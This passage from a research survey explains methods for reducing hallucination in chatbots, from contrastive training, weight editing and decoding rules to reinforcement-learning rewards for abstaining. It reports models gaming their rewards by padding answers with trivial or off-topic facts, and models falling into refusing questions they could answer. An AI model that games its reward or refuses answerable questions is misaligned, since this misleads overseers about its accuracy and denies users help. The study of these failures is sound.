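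For each conversation, MixCL starts from a correct sentence and finds a wrong or irrelevant one that the model might confuse with it. The wrong sentence comes either from a search of Wikipedia or from the model itself. MixCL then replaces a span in the correct sentence with a span of the same type from the wrong one. The example in the paper concerns the French footballer Thierry Henry:

- **Correct:** He was born and raised in Paris.
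- **Wrong:** He was born in Montreal, Quebec, Canada.
- **Mixed:** He was born and raised in Montreal, Quebec, Canada.

Each word zⱼ of the mixed sentence has a marker φⱼ, which is 1 if the word came from the correct sentence and 0 if it came from the wrong one. With x as the conversation, the loss is

−Σ [φⱼ log P(zⱼ | z₁, …, zⱼ₋₁, x) + (1 − φⱼ) log(1 − P(zⱼ | z₁, …, zⱼ₋₁, x))]

The first term rewards a high probability for "He was born and raised in". The second penalises a high probability for "Montreal". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.6, the second term adds 0.92 to the loss, but at 0.1 it adds 0.11. Fine-tuning on the correct sentence alone would make "Paris" more probable but would not specifically penalise "Montreal".

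Three raters used Google to check 100 replies on topics from the training data and 100 on new topics. On familiar topics, the average factuality score rose from 0.76 for plain BART to 0.89 with MixCL, where 1 means every reply was factual. On new topics it rose from 0.82 to 0.87, but that gain could be due to chance. The replies also seemed slightly more human. Sun and colleagues continued some pretraining on Wikipedia during MixCL training so the model would forget fewer facts, but they still list forgetting as a limitation. MixCL replied about five times as fast as the leading systems that searched for a source first.

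### Changing the weights afterwards

A model's adjustable numbers are called weights. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tried to find the weights that contribute most to hallucination and reduce their influence.

They first fine-tuned Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, on ordinary dialogue, which produced a model with weights θ₀. They then trained a copy of this model on unsupported replies to create an "anti-expert" with weights θ_AE, which hallucinates more. The difference, τ = θ_AE − θ₀, is the change in each weight from this further training. An older method, task arithmetic, subtracts the same fraction of every change from θ₀, which may damage weights that the model needs for good replies.

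Elastic weight removal therefore estimates how important each weight is, using a quantity called Fisher information. For each example, it measures how steeply the log probability of the reply changes as the weight changes, squares that slope, and averages the squares. Let f₀ be a weight's importance for ordinary dialogue and f₁ its importance for the unsupported replies. The new weight is

θ′ = (λ₀f₀θ₀ − λ₁f₁τ) / (λ₀f₀ + λ₁f₁)

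where λ₀ and λ₁ set the overall strength of each part. Suppose that both are 1 and that the anti-expert moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.2, so τ is 0.2. If f₀ is 9 and f₁ is 1, the new weight is 0.88, close to the original. If f₀ is 1 and f₁ is 9, it is −0.08, so the method has all but removed the weight. Most of that drop comes from the division. Even if the anti-expert had left the weight at 1.0, the result would be 0.1.

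Creating the anti-expert takes extra training and a supply of unsupported replies, but the finished model runs at its normal speed. For Wizard of Wikipedia, Daheim and colleagues used the labels from FaithDial. For other datasets, they paired each reply with a snippet from a random conversation, which worked about as well.

Three graduate students judged the results. The table shows their ratings on Wizard of Wikipedia, with the two-point scale for paraphrasing converted to percentages.

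| Model | Supported by source | Paraphrased, not copied | Cooperativeness (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 72.3% | 19% | 1.74 |
| With control tokens | 85.5% | 12% | 1.58 |
| With tokens and task arithmetic | 88.8% | 16% | 1.58 |
| With tokens and elastic weight removal | 96.8% | 8% | 1.50 |
| With elastic weight removal and a paraphrasing expert | 75.1% | 25% | 1.62 |

### Faithful replies that copy

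The most faithful model in this table copied heavily in 92% of its replies. Copying is an easy way to be faithful, since the source nearly always supports a sentence taken from it. Control tokens even steer a model toward high word overlap with the source.

Daheim and colleagues tried to address this with the paraphrasing expert in the last row. They trained another copy of the model on replies that used the source's vocabulary without copying long passages, then added what it had learned. Paraphrasing rose above the original Flan-T5's level, but the gain in faithfulness shrank to under three points and was not statistically significant. On a collection of customer-service conversations, the same combination raised the share of supported replies from 89.7% to 94.7% but lowered the share of paraphrased ones from 71% to 49%. Daheim and colleagues suspect their automatic selection of examples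 worked badly there because many of the human replies end with a follow-up question.

FaithDial suggests that the trade-off depends on what the training rewards. The workers who wrote its training responses were not allowed to copy from the source, and when T5 was trained on them, its score for using the source in a new way rose from 1.95 to 2.43 out of 4 as hallucinations fell. When Dziri and colleagues added control tokens to the same training, that score dropped to 1.42 and cooperativeness fell from 3.63 to 2.55. Hallucinations fell by only about two points, so the tokens were not worth adding once the data was clean.

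### Recent methods without training

Researchers also train models for truthfulness with reinforcement learning, but two recent methods aim to improve faithfulness without further training. The first, Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), changes only how the model picks each word. Yang, Si and Lin designed it to avoid flat, copied prose (*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, 2025).

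For every candidate word, CoDe computes one score with the source in the model's input and another without it, then mixes them:

score = α × (score with source) + (1 − α) × (score without source)

The scores without the source favour natural conversation, while those with it favour the right facts. The value of α changes from word to word. It rises when the model is more confident with the source than without it. It also rises when the two sets of probabilities disagree, which may mean the model's memory conflicts with the source. CoDe then reranks the top candidates, favouring words closely related to the source. In one example, this replaces the model's claim that Michael Jordan played 14 seasons with the source's figure of 15.

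The next table gives automatic scores for Llama 2 7B on FaithDial. Context-aware decoding is a competing method that makes the model rely more on the source. Higher is better in every column.

| Decoding rule | Judged faithful | Variety of wording | Use of source without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.9% | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| Top-k sampling | 75.3% | 36.2 | 34.5 |
| Context-aware decoding | 90.4% | 29.2 | 21.7 |
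| CoDe | 90.8% | 35.6 | 29.9 |

CoDe is as faithful as context-aware decoding and copies much less. But it is too strong to say that it "breaks" the trade-off between faithfulness and avoiding copying, because it copies about as much as greedy decoding. Without the reranking step, its score for avoiding copying rose to 33.9, but its faithfulness fell to 85.5%, below that of greedy decoding. Human judges preferred CoDe to greedy decoding for naturalness by 1.5 to 1, and rated it the most faithful of the methods they compared.

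CoDe's gains may be smaller for larger models. With Qwen 2.5, it improved on greedy decoding by 2.4 points in the 3-billion-weight version, 1.6 in the 7-billion version and 0.7 in the 14-billion version, the largest model Yang and colleagues tested. CoDe also has to calculate two sets of probabilities for each word, and it needs access to the model's internal states, which users of commercial chatbots generally don't have.

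The second method edits weights, as elastic weight removal does, but needs no anti-expert. Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, developed it mainly for models that describe images. They run a model on pairs of truthful and hallucinated outputs and compare its internal states. For each direction in those states, let s be how much the truthful states vary and d how much the hallucinated ones depart from them. The method multiplies that direction by

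(s / (s + d))ᵃ

where a sets the strength. With a at 10, a direction in which s and d are equal shrinks to 0.1% of its size, while one in which d is a hundredth of s keeps about 90%. Ali and colleagues build this filter into the weights once, so replies take no longer.

They also tried it on FaithDial with Dream 7B, a language model that refines a whole reply over several steps instead of writing word by word. An automatic critic flagged 85.9% of the replies as unfaithful before the edit and 75.4% after it. This is a real improvement, but most replies are still unfaithful by this measure.

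### Dependence on automatic scores

That critic is a classifier from the FaithDial project, trained on 14,000 hallucinated replies in Wizard of Wikipedia and 20,000 supported ones, including the workers' rewritten replies. It can badly undercount hallucinated replies. For T5 trained on the original conversations, it flagged 46.5% of replies, fairly close to the 55.8% that human raters found. For T5 trained on FaithDial, it flagged only 4.3%, while the raters found 23.2%. It therefore overstated the benefit of the cleaned data, and the reason may be that it had partly learned to recognise the workers' style, which the second model imitates.

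Such a score also leaves little room to measure further progress. When Daheim and colleagues applied elastic weight removal to a model trained on FaithDial, the critic's figure fell from 0.3% to 0.1%. Another measure, which generates questions about a reply and checks the answers against the source, didn't change.

The size of a measured improvement can also depend on the judge. In a separate set of FaithDial results, Ali and colleagues report that unfaithful replies fell from 92% to 74% according to the critic, but from 93% to 50% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

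Dialogue is still hard for newer detectors. Goswami and Kurra (2025), in *HALT-RAG*, combined two entailment classifiers with simple measures such as word overlap. Their detector was right about 98% of the time on question answering but only 73% on dialogue, where 29% of the responses it flagged were not hallucinations and it missed 22% of those that were. They attribute the weaker result to the detector reading text in separate blocks, so that it fails to track the conversation.

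Rashkin and colleagues recognised that a model would do well on the measures used to steer it, so they relied more on human ratings. Word overlap correlated strongly with the raters' faithfulness scores (0.83), and entailment fairly strongly (0.68). Neither correlated with relevance, so these measures don't detect when a model tuned to them stops answering the user.

A reply can also overlap heavily with its source and still be plainly wrong. In one test conversation, a user asks whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill that bears his name. The source credits Michael Boehm of Batavia, Illinois. GPT-2 with control tokens wrongly replied "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois", although nearly every word came from the source.

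### Wrong, missing and irrelevant sources

A faithful model repeats its source's mistakes. Rashkin and colleagues warn that people could misuse their method by supplying unreliable sources, and advise developers to check where their evidence comes from. CoDe could make a bad source more harmful because it gives the source more weight when it conflicts with the model's memory. This helps when the memory is wrong, as with Jordan's 15 seasons, but it could also replace a correct memory with a false claim.

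FaithDial includes replies, written by its workers, that admit when the source lacks the answer. On 200 questions whose answers were not in the snippet, a T5 model trained on FaithDial with a contrastive loss replied appropriately 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a T5 model trained on the original conversations. The training methods also differed, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

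Researchers have given less attention to irrelevant sources. Daheim and colleagues assumed that the model already had the correct document, so that they could study how it writes the reply separately from the search. Their method for creating an anti-expert suggests why this assumption matters, because pairing good replies with random snippets was enough to teach a model to hallucinate. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on the results of a poor search engine could do the same by accident. Goswami and Kurra also tested their detector only with clean, relevant sources, and they describe noisy search results as an important problem that they did not evaluate.

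## Rewarding true answers and admissions of ignorance

A chatbot often has no source to rely on, so it must either answer from memory or abstain. Reinforcement learning can change which it does, because it scores replies that the model itself produces, including its mistakes and refusals. The developer sets the score for each outcome, and small changes to these scores can produce a model that always or never abstains.

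### When only correct answers count

Developers often teach models to reason by training them on maths and coding problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then scores the same as a mistake, as it does on most benchmarks. If the model tries a problem several times and succeeds once, training makes the successful attempt more probable and any "I don't know" responses less probable. None of the problems trains the model to admit ignorance more often.

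In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how such training affects refusals. They trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights each, on about 40,000 competition maths problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Some came from existing collections, and others were solvable problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered, for example by deleting a fact needed to solve them.

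In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. Without the words "starting from 1", the problem has more than one possible answer. Given that version, a model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before it was trained on maths, and 8% afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B ended up refusing 1% or less on all three test sets. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those, the Qwen model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although it had trained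 only on maths. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school maths and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

Recognizing that a question has no answer and recognizing that one has forgotten the answer are different skills. For example, a question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation has an answer, but nothing in its wording indicates that the model doesn't know it. Shi and colleagues also tested accuracy only on maths, so the 99% may partly result from the model becoming too ready to refuse factual questions of any kind.

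Reasoning models seem to make more false claims when they write at length. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two of them with similar models that don't reason before answering. Averaged over six sets of questions that need long answers, DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than Qwen 2.5 32B's. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on maths and code neglects factuality, although the paired models differ in other ways too.

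### A price for wrong answers

Developers can also penalize errors in the training reward, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. In a three-way reward, a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected reward of (1 + λ)q − λ. As on a test that deducts points for wrong answers, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if q is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ = 1.

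Researchers often call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should decline to decide. Training only makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored well. The model doesn't calculate when to guess, as a student who read the rule could, so it may not end up following the rule.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with this reward and λ = 1. It compared the reward with several alternatives, including R-Tuning, a supervised method from 2023 that teaches refusal by example, and a two-way reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. In the paper's version of R-Tuning, the model tries each training question 256 times. If every attempt is wrong, the model is fine-tuned to say "I don't know" instead of giving the correct answer.

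The table gives percentages of questions, averaged over four sets of factual questions, with no documents supplied. The abstention figures are 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
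| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Both methods that ignore abstention wiped it out and increased wrong answers. R-Tuning cut wrong answers but also lost more than a third of Llama's right ones and more than half of Qwen's. TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half for Llama and by almost four fifths for Qwen, and cost one point of right answers for Llama and four for Qwen. When the trained Llama answered, it was right 60% of the time, up from 38%. (The fall in hallucinations from 43.5% to 19.4% in the paper's abstract is for a single test set, with search results supplied.)

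These averages are above the 50% threshold, but results on individual test sets sometimes fall below it. On MuSiQue, where questions require combining several facts, Llama was right on only 34% of the questions it answered and Qwen on 40%. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. So the training made the models more cautious on hard questions, but not cautious enough to maximize their reward.

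### How training can end in constant refusal

TruthRL uses a common training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question the model writes a group of replies, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward r with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable.

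Suppose the model writes eight replies to a hard question, six of them wrong and two of them "I don't know". With λ = 1, each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and each abstention gets 0, so the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each abstention an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. This strongly pushes the model towards abstaining, although none of the eight replies was correct and it has learned nothing about the answer.

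Pushing the model toward abstaining makes sense on this question. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so it can also become more likely to abstain on questions it could have answered. Groups that contain a correct answer counteract this. If four replies are right and four abstain, for example, each abstention gets an advantage of −1. The outcome depends on which kind of group is more common. If the model comes to abstain every time, all the replies in a group earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

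In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. When each training step used 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything, which they call the "abstention trap".

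*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) suggests when to expect a model to abstain. The researchers trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying amount *a* for abstaining. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2*q* − 1 > *a*, which means *q* must exceed (1 + *a*)/2.

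| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen 3 4B: right | Qwen 3 4B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to such rewards. The figures also fit a more specific explanation, that a model starts abstaining on most questions when the break-even probability exceeds its average accuracy. Before training, with no option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen got 67.5%. Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% as soon as the break-even probability rose above its average accuracy. The break-even probability stayed below Qwen's average accuracy, and Qwen never began abstaining on most questions.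 The test set had only about 100 questions, so individual figures could easily be off by several points, but Granite's jump is much too large to be chance.

### Finding the answers before teaching refusal

Gao and colleagues changed both the reward and the training schedule. Their KARL reward scores an abstention according to the other replies to the same question. If at least one reply is correct, the question counts as solvable, and abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1.

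This alone would not avoid the trap. For the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the new rewards are −1 and +1, and after normalisation the advantages are again −0.58 and +1.73. The timetable deals with this by splitting training into two stages. In the first stage, half the questions use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group with no correct answer has no effect on the model. This gives the model time to get better at recalling answers. The other half use the KARL reward, which preserves some abstentions. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward.

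The results on Natural Questions, again as percentages, show what each reward does to the same two models.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Plain reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
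| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

KARL is the only method here that gave both models more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they had at the start. Whether it beats the three-way reward depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If each one subtracts a point, KARL scores higher with Llama (26.0 against 23.4) but lower with Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). Qwen gave almost five times as many wrong answers with KARL as with the three-way reward, probably because one lucky correct answer is enough for a question to count as "solvable", and the model is then penalized as much for abstaining on it as for getting it wrong. Gao and colleagues prefer a combined score that gives zero to a model that always abstains, and KARL scores higher on that measure with both models.

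Qwen also did worse with the three-way reward in the KARL experiments than in *TruthRL*. On Natural Questions, its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9% in the KARL experiments, compared with a fall from 27.7% to 23.5% in *TruthRL*. Differences in the training questions and settings may explain the gap, which suggests that the method is sensitive to them.

The mixture of rewards in the first stage also matters. When every question in that stage used the plain reward, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not reverse this. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, and the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues had the same problem with Granite on open-ended maths, where it almost never abstained from the start.

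### The collapse law

Developers using reinforcement learning usually add a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from where they started. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions this penalty fails to stop a model that answers nearly everything from turning into one that answers nothing.

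In their model, each question has a number v that sets the probability p of answering, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). If v₀ is the starting value and β is the strength of the anchor, then training changes v at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket is the expected reward for answering, and the last part is the anchor's pull back towards v₀. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model stops answering, the effects of the reward for answering easy questions and of the anchor's pull therefore both shrink.

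If v could adjust separately for each question, this would do little harm, because v would rise for the questions worth answering and fall for the others. The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, the model sometimes abstains during training, and the questions share a limited internal signal of confidence, so that hard questions lower v for easy ones. The average reward then climbs from below zero towards zero, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement.

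Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to be one of two, meaning "answer" or "refuse". On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of choosing to answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, as a control, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that penalties on hard questions had caused the model to refuse easy ones.

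A single run with the 7B version also collapsed within ten steps. It refused nearly everything for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to a median of 1.0. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts that it can take extremely long, and few developers would keep training a model in that state for thousands of steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can also cancel out the size of the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven abstentions. The answer's advantage is √7, or about +2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. Once answers are rare, the model therefore trains as though λ were 1. A developer who sets λ = 4.5 wants the model to answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but the training favours answering whenever confidence is above 50%.

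Their repair is to stop treating abstention as an action during training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term, known as the Brier score, is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, the system shows an answer only if c is above the chosen threshold. The weight α must be greater than 1. Without the αY term, a model could raise its reward by becoming less accurate, because a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence earns the maximum of 1.

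With α = 2, the share of questions that the 1.5B model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model, again in one run, answered 98% of questions and reached 94% accuracy. In these experiments, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state. It is still unknown whether a model could learn to state its confidence in words this way.

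Che and colleagues offer two reasons why Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse. With λ = 1 the normalisation doesn't distort the penalty, and curated questions or search results may have made answering earn more reward on average than refusing. The second reason is less convincing for the runs without search results, because both models began with more wrong answers than right ones on all four test sets. The training questions may have been easier than the test questions, or a model that can refuse in its own words may behave differently from one that must choose between two tokens.

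### Stating the target in the question

A fixed λ trains the model to have one attitude to risk. Kalai and colleagues had suggested stating the penalty in each question instead. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to train a model to do this. The prompt gives a target p, and the model should answer only if it has at least that chance of being right. Setting λ = p/(1 − p) makes the threshold p. A similar earlier attempt failed because the model behaved much the same whatever target it received.

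In the group of eight replies, a target of 50% gives rewards of −1 and 0. A target of 90% gives rewards of −9 and 0, but the standard deviation is also nine times as large, so the advantages are still −0.58 and +1.73. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the target almost never affected training.

He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The abstentions in that group now get +0.75 at the lower target and +6.75 at the higher one. This preserves the signal, but questions with a high target can then dominate training, so they multiply all the rewards for a given target by (1 − p)ᵇ and raise b gradually from 0 to 1. When b reaches 1, a 90% target gives 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. This scaling keeps the rewards small without changing the break-even probability.

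Raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% made a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 abstain on about 49% of questions, up from about 19%, averaged over eight tests of maths, science and factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points below the 90% target.

The improvement was smallest on hard factual questions, where this kind of caution matters most. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short questions of this type, the 30-billion-weight model fell short of its targets by an average of 37 points, about the same as a model trained only to be correct. The training led it to answer fewer questions and so make fewer errors, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves fewer good answers to separate from the bad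 ones.

They also compared their method with RLCR, which resembles Che and colleagues' repair in that the model reports a confidence and a separate rule decides whether to show the answer. On a score that counts both correctness and willingness to answer, averaged over the eight tests, RLCR did better with the 4B model (0.173 against 0.153) and worse with the 30B model (0.146 against 0.188). The results show that direct training need not collapse, perhaps because many of the targets were low enough for answering to be worthwhile, but they leave open whether a model should learn to abstain directly.

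### Scoring long answers claim by claim

These rewards treat each reply as right, wrong or an abstention, but a biography can contain forty correct statements and three false ones. To score a biography, a program splits it into single claims, searches for evidence on each, and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

An early use of such scores was factuality preference tuning, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Chen and colleagues describe it, an automatic checker compares pairs of answers to the same question, and the model then trains to prefer the more factual answer, y⁺, to the less factual one, y⁻. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

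−log σ(β log[P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)] − β log[P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)])

where P is the probability under the current model, P₀ is the probability under the original one, β controls how far the model may drift, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. No checking happens during training itself, since the pairs are ready beforehand.

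A model trained to prefer the more accurate of two answers can do well without knowing any more. The easiest way to make an answer more accurate is to leave things out, so the preferred answers tend to be shorter, and the model may just learn to be brief. When Chen and colleagues built such pairs, they kept only those in which the two answers differed in length by no more than about 10%.

Their main method scores new answers during training, which gives the model more chances to find shortcuts. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and accurate, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

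The reward they settled on has a term for each problem. If an answer contains T claims, of which F are supported, it earns

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term is close to the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. In the third, B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise, which discourages irrelevant facts. (Here λ is just a weight, not a penalty for errors.)

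Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all true, and another makes 50, of which 40 are true. The short answer scores higher on the first term, 0.91 to 0.78. The second term is 2.40 for the short answer and 3.71 for the long one, so the long answer scores higher overall once λ is above about 0.1, despite its ten false claims. The choice of λ determines how many errors a fuller answer can contain and still score higher.

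Across six test sets, training reduced the model's share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. A language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time. Chen and colleagues also sped up the checker, VeriScore, from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds. They used the original version for the final tests, which gives partial evidence that the model had not just learned to exploit the faster one. But both versions follow the same procedure, so neither would catch an error that the procedure systematically misses.

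### Padding and caution in medical answers

A model can also lower its error rate by adding trivial truths. Suppose a reward subtracts the share of false claims. An answer with 2 false claims out of 10 has an error rate of 20%. If the model adds 30 obvious facts, the rate drops to 5%, but both false claims remain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against this kind of behaviour by adding a penalty for length and a separate reward for general quality.

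*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate fix for a medical chatbot from the Chinese company Baichuan. The chatbot's previous version had trained on lists of things that a good medical answer should include. As its scores levelled off, it added rarer clinical details, which could earn a few more points but were more often wrong. In the paper's comparison, a plain penalty for false claims reduced hallucinations but badly damaged the quality of the answers.

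Their reward first groups claims that mean nearly the same thing, so repeating a fact in different words earns nothing. It then weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, with the aim of making core statements count for more than marginal ones. Finally, it applies the penalty only to answers that are already good. If R is the score for medical quality, from 0 to 1, then the penalty's strength is

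σ(10 × (R − 0.85)/0.2)

which is under 1% at R = 0.75, 50% at 0.85 and over 99% at 0.95. A poor answer gains almost nothing from being cautious, so the model has to become useful first.

The weighting may not work as intended, because a trivial fact in a sentence of its own closely resembles that sentence and so would also get a high weight. Grouping removes repetition, but not a series of different trivial facts. The quality gate is probably the more important part of the fix.

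Still, the overall result is good. The next table compares three models on HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions: the finished model, a version without this training, and GPT-5.2.

| Model | Quality score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

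Refuted claims fell by almost half, while quality fell by about one point. The same kind of checker was used to calculate the reward and to score the test, although the test used a stronger program to extract claims and searched for fresh evidence each time.

The checker was less thorough during training. The small model that extracted claims found about 73% of those that GPT-5 found. To avoid thousands of searches, the system also reused earlier verdicts on claims that looked similar, which cut searches by about 85%. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse could cause the system to confuse two claims that differ only slightly in dosage, a difference that may be critical in medicine.

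They also tested the model separately on the claims it had got wrong, to see whether the remaining errors reflect what it "believes". They describe most of these as honest errors, in which the answer matches a false belief stored in the model, but only 44.9% of the refuted claims fully matched what the model said when tested. The factuality reward increased that match, which suggests that it taught the model to use its knowledge more consistently rather than giving it new facts.

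### From test questions to conversations

Baichuan-M3 has 235 billion weights, but the experiments on abstention used much smaller models, most with 8 billion weights or fewer and the largest with 30 billion. A larger model can answer more questions correctly, so training should push it less towards abstaining, but it may also be better at exploiting flaws in the reward. Only one of Che and colleagues' two models recovered from the collapse, but a single run of the larger model is not enough to establish a trend.

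The abstention experiments also relied mainly on questions with short answers that a program can mark. In ordinary conversation, a useful reply might give a name with confidence, hedge on the date and admit ignorance about the rest. Gao and colleagues say their three outcomes don't suit such replies well. The teams of Gao, Wei, Che and He do not report testing their trained models in conversations of several turns, where a user might add information or insist on an answer.

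Training a model on short factual questions also changes how it performs on other tasks, and not always for the better. After training on Natural Questions with the three-way reward, Llama abstained on 28% of a set of reasoning puzzles, up from 2%, and its share of right answers fell from 64% to 53%. On biomedical questions, that share fell from 56% to 39%. With KARL, it fell only to 62.5% on the puzzles and rose slightly on the biomedical questions.

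Even a method that seems to lose no right answers can give fewer of them than another training method would, because the usual comparison is with the model before training. On Natural Questions, Llama was right 42.7% of the time with KARL and 56.3% with the plain reward that never favours abstaining. For every 100 questions, KARL gave 27 fewer wrong answers and about 14 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. It probably does for a question about a drug dose. For a half-remembered film title that the user can check in seconds, the model that guesses may be more useful.

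## Correcting a draft against a knowledge graph

A developer can also correct a chatbot's replies before the user sees them, without retraining the chatbot. Dziri and colleagues built an early system of this kind, Neural Path Hunter, in 2021. It finds names in a draft that the knowledge graph does not support and replaces them with names from the graph. Because the chatbot itself doesn't change, the same system can correct drafts from several chatbots.

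### Repairing the Roald Dahl reply

GPT-2's draft was "Yes he did. He also wrote The Time Machine and The Invisible Man." A separate model, the *critic*, takes the draft, the conversation and its triples as input and labels each word as hallucinated or not. It labels both titles as hallucinated, and the system blanks them out, leaving "He also wrote ___ and ___."

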